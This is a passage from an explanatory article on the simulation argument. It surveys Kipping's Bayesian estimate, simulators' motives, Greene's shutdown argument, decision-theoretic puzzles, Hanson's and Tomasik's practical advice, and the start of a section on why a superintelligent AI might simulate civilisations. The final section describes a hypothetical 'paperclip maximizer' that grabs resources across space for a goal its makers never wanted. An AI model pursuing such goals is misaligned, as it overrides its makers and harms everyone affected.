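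Thomas offers several tentative answers. One is that evidence consists only of how things appear, and a simulated world can also appear vast and lifeless. He prefers the view that evidence can include facts about the outside world. In that case, he suggests, the way things appear may itself support my being simulated so strongly that I don't know how large or old my world is. Even if I do know, it might be reasonable to stop relying on that knowledge. He also points out that if the expected ratio is extremely high, only a dramatic failure of Admissibility would save the conclusion that I am original.

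Birch's complaint therefore still applies, but to a different step. Thomas assumes that he is original before using either kind of evidence, so he no longer treats the evidence about computers as more trustworthy than the evidence about hands. But he still has to explain why someone who really has physical hands, and can see them, should reason as if they had only the appearance of hands.

### Equal weight on simulations and no simulations

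In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping uses almost no evidence about the world. He is responding to claims such as Elon Musk's that the chance we are in base reality is one in billions. He thinks people who make such claims count simulated realities on the assumption that they exist, without allowing for the possibility that they don't.

Kipping compares two hypotheses, giving each a starting probability of 1/2. The physical hypothesis, which combines Bostrom's first two propositions, is that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious people in them, either because nobody can or because nobody chooses to. The simulation hypothesis, as Kipping defines it, is that a base civilisation does run them, and there are N simulated realities in total. At first he uses only Descartes's evidence that I am a thinking being in some kind of reality. This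 is certain under both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 1/2.

If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly in base reality. If the other is true, the chance is 1 in N + 1. Averaging the two gives:

Pr(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With one simulated reality, the chance of being in base reality is 75%. With nine it is 55%, and with a million it is 50.00005%. This chance is always above one half because the physical hypothesis contributes one half and the other hypothesis adds the rest.

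Kipping then takes into account that we have not run any such simulations ourselves. In his model, the base civilisation runs λ simulations, some of those run λ more, and so on until there is too little computing power to continue. When there are many levels, about 1 − 1/λ of all realities are at the bottom and run no simulations. The fraction that run none is 1 under the physical hypothesis. Our lack of simulations therefore favours the physical hypothesis very slightly, and the chance that we are in base reality becomes 1/(2 − 1/λ). This is about 53% if λ is 10 and approaches one half as λ grows.

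This second calculation treats "we have not run any simulations" as if it meant "we never will". On the simulation hypothesis, the base civilisation runs simulations by definition, so Kipping concludes that a civilisation that has run none cannot be the base one. But the base civilisation had a long history before it ran its first simulation, and people living then would have observed the same thing we do. Correcting this changes the result little, because people who have not yet run simulations are common on both hypotheses. If we did start running them, Kipping's model would imply that we are very likely simulated, though Thomas disputes that this must raise the odds.

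The result depends heavily on the equal starting probabilities. If the simulation hypothesis has a starting probability q, the chance that we are in base reality is (1 − q) + q/(N + 1), which for large N is almost exactly 1 − q. Setting q to 1/2 gives just over one half, but setting it to 0.9 gives just over 10%. The conclusion that we are more likely than not in base reality therefore does little more than restate the starting assumption. Kipping accepts that one could challenge the equal probabilities, and suggests that one half may be too high for the simulation hypothesis because it is more complex. He therefore regards one half as the highest probability anyone should give to our being simulated.

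One could also challenge how Kipping groups the possibilities, because the result of weighting theories equally depends on how they are counted. Dividing credence evenly among Bostrom's three propositions would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of one third, but Kipping merges the first two, which raises it to a half. Dividing the simulation hypothesis into several versions, and giving each as much weight as the physical hypothesis, would raise it further. Evidence about computing power or the motives of advanced civilisations could help to set the weights, but using it again raises the question of whether it describes base reality.

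Kipping also assumes that existing is no better evidence for a world with a million simulated realities than for a world with none. He says his result doesn't depend on how we sample ourselves, because counting people instead of realities gives the same answer if each reality contains about as many people. The two counts do agree in that case, but SIA also gives extra weight to the hypothesis with more people. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the chance of being in base reality under SIA is 2/(N + 2), where N is the number of simulated realities. That is about two in a million when N is a million.

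## Would advanced civilisations choose to run ancestor simulations?

Bostrom's second proposition is that almost no mature civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations. The more simulations each interested civilisation runs, the smaller the interested fraction must be. For at most half of all people like us to be simulated, the average number of simulations per civilisation must be at most one. This average is f_P f_I N_I, where f_P is the fraction of civilisations that mature, f_I is the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested, and N_I is the average number of simulations each interested one runs. If a tenth of civilisations mature and each interested one runs a billion simulations, f_I can be at most 1/(0.1 × 10^9), or one mature civilisation in 100 million.

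| Simulations per interested civilisation | Largest f_I if f_sim is at most 50% | Largest f_I if f_sim is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 900 million |

The limit for individuals is even lower, because a civilisation counts as interested if just a few of its members are. If a mature civilisation has ten billion members who decide independently, and each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations, only about one person in 10^18 could both want to run them and be able to.

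Bostrom says that the second proposition requires "a strong convergence" among advanced civilisations, because independent choices would not produce that kind of unanimity. Convergence need not be improbable if a single reason applies to all of them. Every civilisation that tries to build a perpetual-motion machine, for example, will fail for the same reason. The likelihood of convergence therefore depends on whether any reason for not running ancestor simulations is nearly as general.

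### What simulators might want

Jenkins (2006) predicts in *Historical Simulations* that a future society will very likely want to create many completely realistic historical simulations. In a notice about the paper, *20.283 ethical & legal issues of historical simulation*, he lists four uses: reflective nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence, and backing up civilisation in dangerous times. Bostrom (2001) had already suggested several reasons in a mailing-list message, *Re: New website: The Simulation Argument*, including curiosity, art, the wish to act out the life of a famous person, and providing a "habitat for diseased or uploaded people".

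These motives would not all raise f_sim equally. To raise it much, simulators need to create conscious people with lives like ours, and to do so many times over.

Historical research comes closest to requiring all of this. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene gives the example of studying what caused the First World War. A single rerun would reveal little, so researchers would need a very large number, each with slightly different starting conditions, to see which changes tended to prevent the war. Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* quotes Bostrom on what rerunning history could show about our own period, such as how likely a civilisation at our stage is to reach maturity and what the successful ones did to get there. Anyone who wanted to know that would have a reason to simulate the early twenty-first century.

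It is less clear whether such research needs conscious subjects. Greene argues that simulated people who behaved like real people would need nearly the same computation as a human mind, and so would be conscious if substrate-independence is true. But two systems can behave alike while computing in different ways, so one might be conscious and the other not. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad points out that a simulation of nuclear winter could help people plan a recovery whether or not anyone inside it has experiences. He expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds, even in a future where simulated minds outnumber humans. Crude models of farmers would probably be enough to study historical grain prices, but studying why a cabinet chose war in 1914 might require something much closer to working brains.

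Simulations made for entertainment or teaching may not need many conscious observers. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) lists both as purposes that could justify the expense, along with museum exhibits and data for training machine-learning systems. A crowd in a simulated Rome might convince a visitor even if its members felt nothing. Greene adds that one or a few runs would be enough to entertain someone.

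Commerce could increase the number of simulations. Katsamakas describes how an organisation could run a simulation as an internal project, sell access to it as a service, or open it as a platform on which others offer their own content. Services and platforms would let people who could never afford a planet-sized computer pay a subscription instead, so the number of runs can grow with the number of customers. Katsamakas also suggests that a simulation lasting fifteen billion years would be such a poor use of time that it might be evidence against the simulation hypothesis. This objection applies only to simulators who start near the Big Bang and run everything at normal speed, whereas Bostrom's simulators need to simulate only human history.

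Reviving the dead requires consciousness, since an unconscious likeness would not bring anyone back. *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument* considers the resurrection of the body in a simulation. But people revived for a second life would presumably know that they had died, and their experiences would be unlike ours. They would add to f_sim only if the simulators made them relive their first lives.

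### Suffering, boredom and cheaper methods

An accurate ancestor simulation contains every plague and famine in the original history, and its inhabitants really suffer if they are conscious. Bostrom considers whether all advanced civilisations might come to regard running such simulations as wrong. He doubts that it is clearly wrong by our own standards, because most of us think it good that humanity exists, despite its history. He also says that moral agreement would not be enough to prevent them, since people sometimes do what their society considers immoral.

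Greene thinks it extremely hard to say whether creating a world like ours would be permissible. The question involves the old problem of whether a good creator could allow so much evil, and the non-identity problem, which asks whether an act can wrong someone who would never have existed without it. Jenkins used the ethics of medical research as a guide to how simulators might behave. Greene doubts that we can reliably predict the morals of a mature civilisation from trends in our present ethics.

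Concern for suffering can also be a reason to run simulations. Saad notes that simulated tests could spare the outside world some risks, and in some cases reduce participants' suffering or allow them to consent. A government might prefer to try out a dangerous policy on simulated people who feel nothing. If they do feel something, the government has only moved the harm to them, perhaps without knowing it. Saad gives a 40% chance that, if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, we will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds are conscious. Moral objections to simulating suffering would not prevent this, since we would not think the objections applied.

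Greene suggests that the desires of mature civilisations could be so different from ours that people in them would no longer care about the questions ancestor simulations answer or the entertainment they provide. This could easily be true of most people in most civilisations, but to support the second proposition, it would have to be true of practically everyone with the means to run the simulations. Most people today have no interest in Byzantine tax records, but a few scholars devote their careers to them.

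A better general reason to doubt that civilisations would run ancestor simulations is that other methods would use fewer resources, which any civilisation seeking an answer would prefer. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, suggests that simulators who want strategic intelligence could use shorter histories or leave out conscious beings. Leaving out conscious beings would clearly reduce the number of simulated observers, but using shorter histories might not. If researchers replaced each full history with a thousand simulations of a single decade, all with conscious people, they would run fewer ancestor simulations in Bostrom's sense but still simulate many people with experiences like ours. Superintelligent systems might answer historical questions without simulating anyone, although Saad warns against assuming that they will arrive before large research simulations do.

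### Could a ban work?

A legal ban could stop people who have no moral objection to running ancestor simulations and wouldn't find them boring. It would have to be very reliable, because by the highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the brains, a planet-sized computer could run a billion ancestor simulations in about four hours. One brief lapse at any point in a civilisation's long history could therefore defeat the ban. But a planet-sized computer is hard to hide, and smaller machines are much slower. By the same estimate, a computer with a millionth of its power would need nearly 500 years to run a billion simulations, and Drexler's sugar-cube computer would need 475 million years to run one. A government would therefore have to control only the very largest machines, which seems easier than watching every citizen.

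Jenkins expects a future society to overcome any legal obstacles. Saad estimates that if technological progress continues for the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he thinks there is a 60% chance that we run at least thousands of them intentionally, a 40% chance that we run them unwittingly, and a 25% chance that we do neither. The first two overlap because we could do both. The 25% includes about 5% for a universally enforced ban and about 15% for losing control to artificial agents that choose not to run them. His figures imply a 45% chance (0.60 × 0.75) that we run conscious simulations on a large scale.

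These are one philosopher's judgements about any simulation that models at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, so they are not estimates of f_I. The second proposition requires f_I to be close to zero, but if each civilisation independently had a 25% chance of abstaining, about 75% would go ahead. Our chance of abstaining therefore supports the proposition only to the extent that our reasons would also stop almost every other civilisation.

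### Greene's argument from shutdown

Greene suggests that every civilisation unsure whether it is simulated could have a reason not to run ancestor simulations, because doing so might provoke its own simulators to shut it down.

The argument starts from an ordinary computing problem, which Greene calls the hanging problem. If you program a computer to simulate you working at that same computer, the simulated machine has to run the program too, and so does the machine inside that one. The program never finishes. Even without an endless loop, nested simulations use up the original simulators' computing power. Programmers today usually solve such problems by terminating the program, and future simulators might do the same.

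Instead of ending a simulation, the simulators could alter it so that its inhabitants never build simulations of their own. They might change its physics so that the computers fail, or change its people so that they lose the desire. But historians who want to know how real people would have behaved could not use the results. Greene calls this the relevance problem. He thinks that if we are in an ancestor simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment, so we should take seriously the possibility that our simulators would choose to end it.

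Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. All the others live out a natural lifespan. When the program is ready, Margaret has to consider that she may be simulated herself. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if she runs the program, the original probably did too, and she is almost certainly simulated and about to die. If she refuses for reasons that the original would share, the original probably refused as well, and no simulated Margarets exist. Greene concludes that she should not run the program and should believe that she is the original, although decision theorists disagree about whether she may treat her own choice as evidence in this way.

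How much risk she should accept depends on the stakes. If successful simulations have value V for her and termination has value −L, running the program has a positive expected value only if the probability of termination is below V/(V + L). In Greene's example V and L are equal, so the threshold is 50%. For a whole civilisation, L is presumably far larger. Greene compares the case with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, only extreme rewards would have justified continuing the work. The threshold is 0.001% when L is about 100,000 times V.

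A civilisation might hope to find out first whether it is simulated. Physicists have proposed looking for traces of a simulation's grid in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene thinks such tests carry a similar risk, because people who discover they are simulated may behave differently and spoil the research. He compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A test that finds nothing would hardly help, since better simulators would leave no trace. Bostrom also sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use anything as crude as a uniform grid.

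Greene considers several ways our case may differ from Margaret's. Our simulators might allow some nesting of simulations, but we would not know how much. They might move us to a paradise afterwards, but for now he regards this as similar to speculative theology. He also considers the objection that any large computer adds to the computing a simulator must do, which seems to make all advanced technology dangerous. He replies that most technology uses a limited and predictable amount of computing, whereas simulations that can run further simulations have no such limit unless someone imposes one.

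### From danger to abstention

Greene mainly advises civilisations not to run ancestor simulations. Harris goes further and predicts that they won't, concluding that the second proposition is highly probable and the case for thinking we are simulated is weak.

Harris argues that running simulations can endanger a civilisation indirectly, even if it has little reason to expect its own simulations to exhaust the computer in base reality. A civilisation that wants to run simulations should expect some of the people in them to want the same, and sooner or later someone at a deeper level will ask for more computing power than there is. Simulators at any level who foresee this may protect themselves by ending every simulation that starts to run its own. Finding a method that needs less computing power would not remove the worry, because the civilisation would learn only what simulations require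 in the world it can observe.

Harris thinks nuclear weapons and climate change are poor evidence that advanced civilisations would be reckless enough to risk their survival by running ancestor simulations. A country that disarms or cuts emissions alone may lose out to countries that don't, so each has an incentive to carry on even though all would be better off if they all stopped. By contrast, a civilisation benefits from giving up ancestor simulations even if no others do. He adds that any civilisation advanced enough to run them has already survived many dangers, which is some evidence that it takes such dangers seriously.

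These answers make it plausible that most civilisations would be cautious but, as Bostrom replies, a few defecting civilisations or individuals are enough to defeat the argument. Suppose a tenth of civilisations mature, 99.9999% of those abstain, and the rest run a billion simulations each. There would still be 100 simulations per civilisation, and 99% of people like us would be simulated.

Greene anticipates the objection that individuals might run ancestor simulations on their own. If anyone could do this, he says, anyone could presumably also build other devastating technologies, such as deadly nanobots. Civilisations that failed to control these technologies would destroy themselves, so the survivors would have learned to control what their members do. But nanobots kill the people who release them, whereas an original civilisation has no simulators to punish it for running ancestor simulations.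 Original civilisations that were careless about simulations would therefore survive, and the first simulations would come from them.

Fear of termination also affects only those who think they may be simulated. Seth is inclined to think that only living things can be conscious. A civilisation convinced of this would not fear termination, and it would have no moral objection to running simulations, since it would think that nobody inside them could suffer. If it were wrong, it could create billions of conscious people without realising it.

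Harris recognises the irony that, in his argument, civilisations abstain because they can't rule out being simulated, yet their abstention makes it unlikely that anyone is. This also creates a practical difficulty, because a civilisation that accepted his conclusion would have less to fear, and some would then decide that the risk was small enough to take. Whether this would lead civilisations to run simulations after all depends on the question Margaret faces, since a civilisation that treats its own choice as evidence would have to become more worried as soon as it decided to go ahead.

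Abstaining from running ancestor simulations protects a simulated civilisation only if its simulators wait to see what it does. Jenkins expects them to end a simulation at about the point in history when simulation technology became widely available, which he estimates as 2050, and concludes that planning beyond that date is futile. The date is speculative, but if simulators followed such a schedule, abstaining would not protect a civilisation.

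### Sim blockers and simulators' motives

Chalmers uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent the creation of many humanlike simulated minds. He includes two from Bostrom, that most unsimulated civilisations might die out before creating such minds or might choose not to create them. He adds others, such as that conscious humanlike simulations may be impossible. Chalmers mentions ethics, expense and lack of interest as possible reasons for a civilisation to choose not to create such minds.

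Godfrey-Smith complains that defenders of the argument leave the simulators' motives unexplained. Chalmers replies that simulators could have the same motives as people who run simulations now, including science, engineering and prediction. For example, if simulating whole universes became easy enough, scientists could vary the laws of nature to learn what sorts of universe are possible. This is the kind of reason Godfrey-Smith asked for, but it does not show that many of those universes would contain people like us. Greene's historians would have a more direct reason to simulate human lives.

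Chalmers also points out that someone who doubts simulators' motives is choosing one of the options the argument leaves open, not rejecting the argument. Godfrey-Smith has not shown that this option deserves much more credence than the simulation hypothesis. The arithmetic strengthens Chalmers's reply, because even a rare motive could produce many simulations if N_I is very large.

Godfrey-Smith's better reply combines his doubt about motives with his doubt about consciousness. Chalmers treats the two as independent in his 1% estimate, but they are probably connected. If conscious simulations need special hardware, an unconscious one would take fewer resources and serve most of the proposed purposes just as well. A civilisation would then need a specific reason to make its simulated people conscious. But if the right computation is enough for consciousness, researchers who model human brains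 closely will create conscious people whether they want to or not.

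## How should the chance of being simulated enter a decision?

A civilisation deciding whether to run ancestor simulations doesn't know if it is simulated itself, and its decision might be evidence on that question. Bostrom holds that if we ran such simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated. Thomas replies that this doesn't follow, and that finding simulations in our own world could even be strong evidence that we are not simulated.

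### What running simulations would show

Suppose one original civilisation runs 99 simulations of civilisations like itself. It lets about one of them (1%) run simulations of its own and stops the others before they can. Ignoring anyone whom that one exception simulates, there are 100 civilisations, and 99 of them are simulated. If you know all this but not which civilisation is yours, your credence that you are simulated should be 99%. If you then learn that your civilisation can run simulations, your credence should fall to about 50%, because only the original and the one exception can do that.

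Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The odds that you are simulated start at 99 to 1. The original civilisation is certain to be able to run simulations, while a simulated one has a 1% chance. Discovering that your civilisation can run them therefore multiplies the odds by 0.01, to about 1 to 1.

Thomas, who takes the general point from Lewis, gives a case with more levels. People in the original world create 100 simulated worlds, and each of these contains 100 more, which run no simulations. These last worlds make up about 99% of the 10,101 worlds. If you learn that your world runs simulations, the odds that you are simulated fall from 10,100 to 1 to 100 to 1, but you are still about 99% likely to be simulated.

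In both examples, the discovery is evidence that you are original. How confident you should still be that you are simulated depends on how many simulated civilisations run simulations for each original one that does. If that number is m, your credence should be m/(m + 1), which is a half when m is 1 and about 99% when m is 100. Bostrom expects most civilisations to be simulated ones that never run simulations of their own, but this is true in both examples, so we can't infer m from it.

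Bostrom's claim fits someone who doesn't yet know whether anyone runs simulations. Suppose you have a two-thirds credence that nobody ever does and a one-third credence in the 99-simulation case. Your credence that you are simulated is then 33%. When your own civilisation starts running simulations, you can rule out the first possibility, and your credence rises to 50%. You have learned that civilisations do run simulations, which raises your credence, and that you belong to the minority that run them, which lowers it. If you had already believed in the simulations, only the second effect would apply, and your credence would fall.

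Thomas also asks what the evidence is. If you come across a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations, you see computers making noises, but not what is going on inside them. Seeing this makes it more likely that you are simulated only if simulated people are more likely than original people to see it, and Thomas sees no reason why they would be. But if simulators gave all 99 civilisations machines that produced convincing output with nobody inside, the odds would stay at 99 to 1.

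In Thomas's own argument for thinking we are simulated, the discovery raises the expected number of simulated people per original person if we are original. But the discovery is also relevant evidence, so the reference class must include only people whose civilisations run simulations. In the 99-simulation case, this smaller class has only one simulated civilisation for each original one. The discovery also gives us little reason to think we live in one of the simulations we have found, though this is more complicated if they contain exact duplicates of us.

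### Deciding to run them

Finding out that you can run simulations is different from deciding to run them. In the 99-simulation case, suppose the original civilisation and the one exception make the same choice because they reason alike. If you refuse, the original refused too, so no simulations exist and you are certainly the original. If you go ahead, there is a 50% chance that you are simulated. Evidential decision theorists therefore use different probabilities for refusing and going ahead. Causal decision theorists use the same probability for both, because your choice can't change whether somebody simulated you.

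Greene works out what Margaret should do under each theory, given that her program would end any simulation in which she runs it. He gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it a value of 0 in either case.

On the evidential theory, Margaret should not run the program. Running it would be strong evidence that she is one of the copies, so the expected value of running it is close to −1.

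The causal theory uses her present credence that she is simulated. If this is 20%, running the program has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should run it. But as she becomes sure that she will run it, she also becomes sure that she is a copy. Once her credence that she is simulated reaches 80%, the expected value is −0.6, so she should refrain. Deciding to refrain then makes her confident that she is the original, and running the program has a positive expected value again. Greene expects the causal theorists Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce to say that their theory recommends neither act. He thinks that running the program is intuitively irrational and that this kind of instability deserves more study.

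Margaret's difficulty arises because being simulated would be bad news for her. If it were good news, the evidential theory would give her a reason to run the program.

### Could a society make its own afterlife likely?

Bostrom noted in 2003 that if we might be simulated, an afterlife is a real possibility, since simulators could do what they liked with people who had died. A society could act on this idea by committing to run simulations whose inhabitants go on to a long and happy second life, and by passing laws that require every simulation to provide one. The more likely societies like ours are to do this, the more likely that somebody has already done it for us. People who worked towards this goal would therefore gain evidence that an afterlife awaits them and that their dead relatives are already enjoying one.

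A causal decision theorist would say that the proposal confuses getting evidence of a good outcome with causing it. What we build later can't change whether anyone simulated us, and it will affect how our simulators treat us only if they respond to what we do. Seeing the project succeed can still make a causal theorist more hopeful, because it shows that societies like ours do such things, but that hope is no reason to contribute. The remaining reason to contribute is that the simulated people would benefit.

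The proposal appeals more to an evidential theorist, but the chance of an afterlife may still be low. In the 99-simulation case, even a society that is certain the original civilisation kept the same commitment has only a 50% chance of being simulated, and so of having the afterlife. A promise is also weaker evidence than a running simulation, because a society can take comfort from making the promise and then never pay for the computers.

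Long afterlives also use a lot of computing power. If an ordinary life lasts 50 years and the afterlife lasts 1,000, each person needs 21 times as much computation as someone with no afterlife. Suppose the computing power available for simulations is split equally between simulators who provide afterlives and simulators who don't. There will then be 21 people without an afterlife for every person with one, so a simulated person's chance of having an afterlife is 1 in 22, or about 5%. A longer afterlife makes the chance smaller.

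Our living ordinary lives might also count against the hypothesis. In a simulation with 1,000-year afterlives, about 95% of all experience takes place in the afterlife. If you should reason as if your present moment were picked at random from all moments of experience, such afterlives would make finding yourself in an ordinary life 21 times less likely. If you should reason about whole people instead, finding yourself in an ordinary life is no evidence against the hypothesis, because everyone has an ordinary life before the afterlife.

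A commitment could therefore give an evidential theorist some hope of an afterlife. But it would make an afterlife likely only if simulated societies that can make the commitment far outnumbered original ones, and simulators who provide afterlives had much more computing power than those who don't.

### Hanson's advice

The chance that you are simulated might affect your ordinary choices, even if you never have to decide whether to run a simulation. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson applies the general rule of valuing each act by its average result across the worlds you might be in, weighted by their probabilities. If an act is worth 10 to you in base reality and −5 in a simulation, and you think there is a 20% chance that you are simulated, its value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

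Hanson assumes that people have ordinary wants, such as a long life, influence and the good opinion of others. He guesses what simulators want by looking at why people make simulations now. He thinks perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for entertainment. If every simulation reproduced all of history, he says, only people who want to influence the real world or impress real people would have reason to behave differently because they might be simulated. But full detail takes a lot of computation, so many simulations may be small and short.

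He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, made for one guest from the future. It lasts one night and includes only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest goes out for a walk, the partygoers may disappear and people in the street may take their place. A simulated partygoer who wants to live should keep everyone entertained and discourage anyone from leaving, and need not save for retirement.

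We can't know that we are in a simulation like that one, but Hanson thinks the various possibilities push our decisions in some common directions:

| Hanson's advice | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | Most simulations end before the whole of history has run |
| Care less about how your acts affect the rest of the world | Many distant people are crude programs or recordings |
| Make your world look likely to become rich | Simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own past |
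| Take part in pivotal events and keep them going | Simulators are more interested in pivotal people and events |
| Be entertaining, and keep famous people happy | Simulators like drama and often play famous people themselves |
| Live a praiseworthy life | Some simulators reward and punish |

He also suggests preventing too many people from becoming confident that they are simulated, because the simulators might then end the simulation. But if many people in the simulators' own past said they were probably simulated, having too few of us say so might be a problem.

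Bostrom says in his FAQ that, to a first approximation, we should do what we would do if we were not simulated, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind. He thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but are quite weak and partly outweighed by other considerations. The chance that we are not simulated weakens them further.

Hanson's list supports this judgement. He lists violence among the things that make a life dramatic, which would be bad advice if the simulators reward good conduct. His advice to care less about other people applies only to simulations with unconscious extras. Everyone in an ancestor simulation is conscious, so treating any of them as an extra would do real harm.

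A mailing-list reply to Hanson, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, adds that the practical reasons for treating people well still hold in a faithful simulation. It also disputes his advice to live for today. If our descendants are simulating us, human history must have lasted long enough for simulations to become common. That seems to be a reason to expect long lives, but it shows only that the simulators' history was long. They could still end our simulation at any time.

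In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests that if nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everyone has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even people in base reality would then have a selfish reason to behave well, and this would strengthen everyone else's reason. But the prospect of reward can guide us only if we can guess what earns it. Without evidence about the simulators' morals, any act that might earn a reward might also earn a punishment. Someone who made copies to influence a particular agent would want the rule to be easy to guess, but we have no sign of such a rule in our own case.

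### Good deeds that happen many times

Being simulated might matter more to people who want to do as much good as possible. Some of them think our descendants could be so numerous that our effects on people and animals alive now hardly matter, except through their influence on the distant future. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this view overlooks our simulated copies. Most simulations are probably short, because the computing power for one long simulation could run many short ones. Work aimed at the distant future is wasted in a short simulation, but helping those alive now does some good in every simulation where someone does it.

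Tomasik measures experience in years of ordinary human life, with adjustments for simpler minds such as those of insects. His calculation uses five quantities:

- N is the amount of experience that an average advanced civilisation eventually creates.
- E is the amount on Earth over the next century or two.
- F is the fraction of N in simulations of planets like ours, at the stage just before their inhabitants spread into space.
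- T measures how much more intense and easier to control future experience may be.
- D is a discount for how much harder it is to help the distant future reliably.

For every E years of experience on an original planet, there are F × N years on simulated ones. The chance that you are on an original planet is therefore E/(E + FN). If you are, work aimed at the distant future has a value of N × T × D. Work aimed at the near term has a value of E wherever you are. The value of long-term work relative to near-term work is then:

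[E/(E + FN)] × N × T × D / E = T × D / (E/N + F)

He sets D at 1/1,000, the product of one tenth and one hundredth. The tenth reflects that we can be only about 53% sure that an attempt to help the distant future will do good rather than harm, compared with perhaps 75% for near-term help. The hundredth reflects that later generations may undo our work. He sets T at 10,000, which would be right if 0.01% of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets F at one in a million because he guesses that one ten-thousandth of all experience will be in ancestor simulations and that 1% of those will cover our period. He takes E/N to be extremely small, perhaps below 10^-30.

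The table shows his result and three variations, using 10^-30 for E/N:

| T | D | F | Value of long-term work relative to near-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 (no simulations) | 10^31 |
| 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 in a million (Tomasik's estimate) | 10^7 |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Simulations make near-term help 10^24 times more valuable relative to long-term work, but on Tomasik's estimates it is still 10 million times less valuable. Near-term help is more valuable only if T × D is less than F, as in the last row. With his values for T and D, T × D is 10, and F cannot be more than 1, so no number of simulations could make near-term help more valuable. Tomasik thinks the distant future will probably still matter more, though by far less than people assume when they ignore simulations.

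He considers the objection that most simulations might last long enough to have distant futures of their own. He replies that short programs usually outnumber long ones, and that a civilisation able to create N years of experience cannot simulate more than N years of it. The simulated futures we could influence are therefore probably smaller in total than the real ones.

Tomasik is more worried that some kinds of help would lead to more simulations. He thinks many wild animals suffer, and one of his examples of near-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and die there. If we are simulated, simulating fewer animals takes less computation. Simulators might use the spare computation to run more simulations of planets like ours, and total suffering might hardly change.

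### One policy for every copy

Tomasik quotes a reply attributed to Michael Vassar: if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your acts matter a great deal if you are right. Similarly, perhaps we should act as if we were in base reality, because that is where we could affect the whole future.

Whether this works can depend on whether you choose for yourself alone or for all your copies. Tomasik uses "copy" to mean anything that makes the same decisions as you, even if its surroundings differ. Suppose you are 99% sure that nobody runs simulations, but otherwise accept his estimates. If you treat that figure as your own chance of being original, long-term work is again about 10^31 times as valuable as near-term help. But if you choose for every copy, you have to include the 1% chance that there are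 10^24 simulated copies for each original one, all of whom would help those around them. Long-term work is then only about 10^9 times as valuable. Using SIA and considering only yourself also gives 10^9.

The estimate also depends on how many simulated people decide as you do. Researchers who vary the starting conditions of their simulations might produce many Earths without you. If you choose for all your copies, and only one simulated Earth in a thousand contained a copy of you, Tomasik's original figure of 10^7 would rise to 10^10.

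Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is a general theory based on choosing for every copy. Agents who know that they will decide alike pick the policy that gives the best result when all of them follow it. They use the ordinary probability of each possible world and don't need to estimate the chance that they are any particular copy, so they can ignore the dispute between SSA and SIA. Their choice still depends on whose welfare they care about.

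Suppose your community is equally likely to exist only once or to have 99 simulated copies. You can work on the distant future, which produces 200 units of good in base reality and none in a simulation, or you can help your neighbours, which produces 5 units whether or not you are simulated. Your copies will make the same choice.

| What you want to maximise | Working on the distant future | Helping neighbours |
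|---|---|---|
| Total good in all communities | 200 | 252.5 |
| Average good per community | 101 | 5 |
| Good in base reality only | 200 | 5 |

Someone who wants to maximise total good should help their neighbours, while someone who cares about average good, or only about base reality, should work on the distant future. The right choice for a selfish person is less clear, because each copy wants the benefits for itself. Armstrong finds that two reasonable definitions of selfishness lead to different decisions.

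The 200 units already reflect the fact that only copies in base reality can influence the distant future, so this is no reason to ignore what happens in simulations. To choose the last row, you have to think the welfare of simulated people counts for less, which needs a separate defence if they are conscious.

One possible defence is that exact duplicates of an experience add little or no value. The neighbours' relief would then count about the same whether it happened once or a hundred times. Tomasik rejects this view, citing Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe every possible human brain state exists somewhere whatever we do. If duplicates added nothing, causing pain could never make such a universe worse. Tomasik also expects simulations run by different civilisations to differ in detail. They could then contain people who decide as you do but whose neighbours are not exact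 duplicates of yours, and helping those neighbours would count even if duplicates added nothing.

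## Why might a superintelligent AI simulate civilisations like ours?

Historians and entertainers would run simulations because people interest them. A superintelligence, an agent far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, might have a practical reason to simulate human history even if it doesn't care about it. If it plans to expand through space, it may want to know what other superintelligences it will meet.

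### The argument from rivals

*Our Reality*, an essay that appeared on an online forum in 2025, develops this idea at length. Its simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI that puts all the resources it can get into a goal its makers never wanted. (The real goal, the essay adds, is almost certainly not paperclips.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Species like ours often create a superintelligence that expands through space to gather resources for its own goal. We seem likely to do so, and we are probably not very unusual.
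2. Such an AI expects to meet others like it. Knowing what they value would help it decide how much to spend on weapons, avoid destructive wars and make trades.
3. Each rival originates with a species that evolved. There are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than kinds of possible AI, so a good way to learn which AIs exist is to simulate many evolved species up to the point where they build one.
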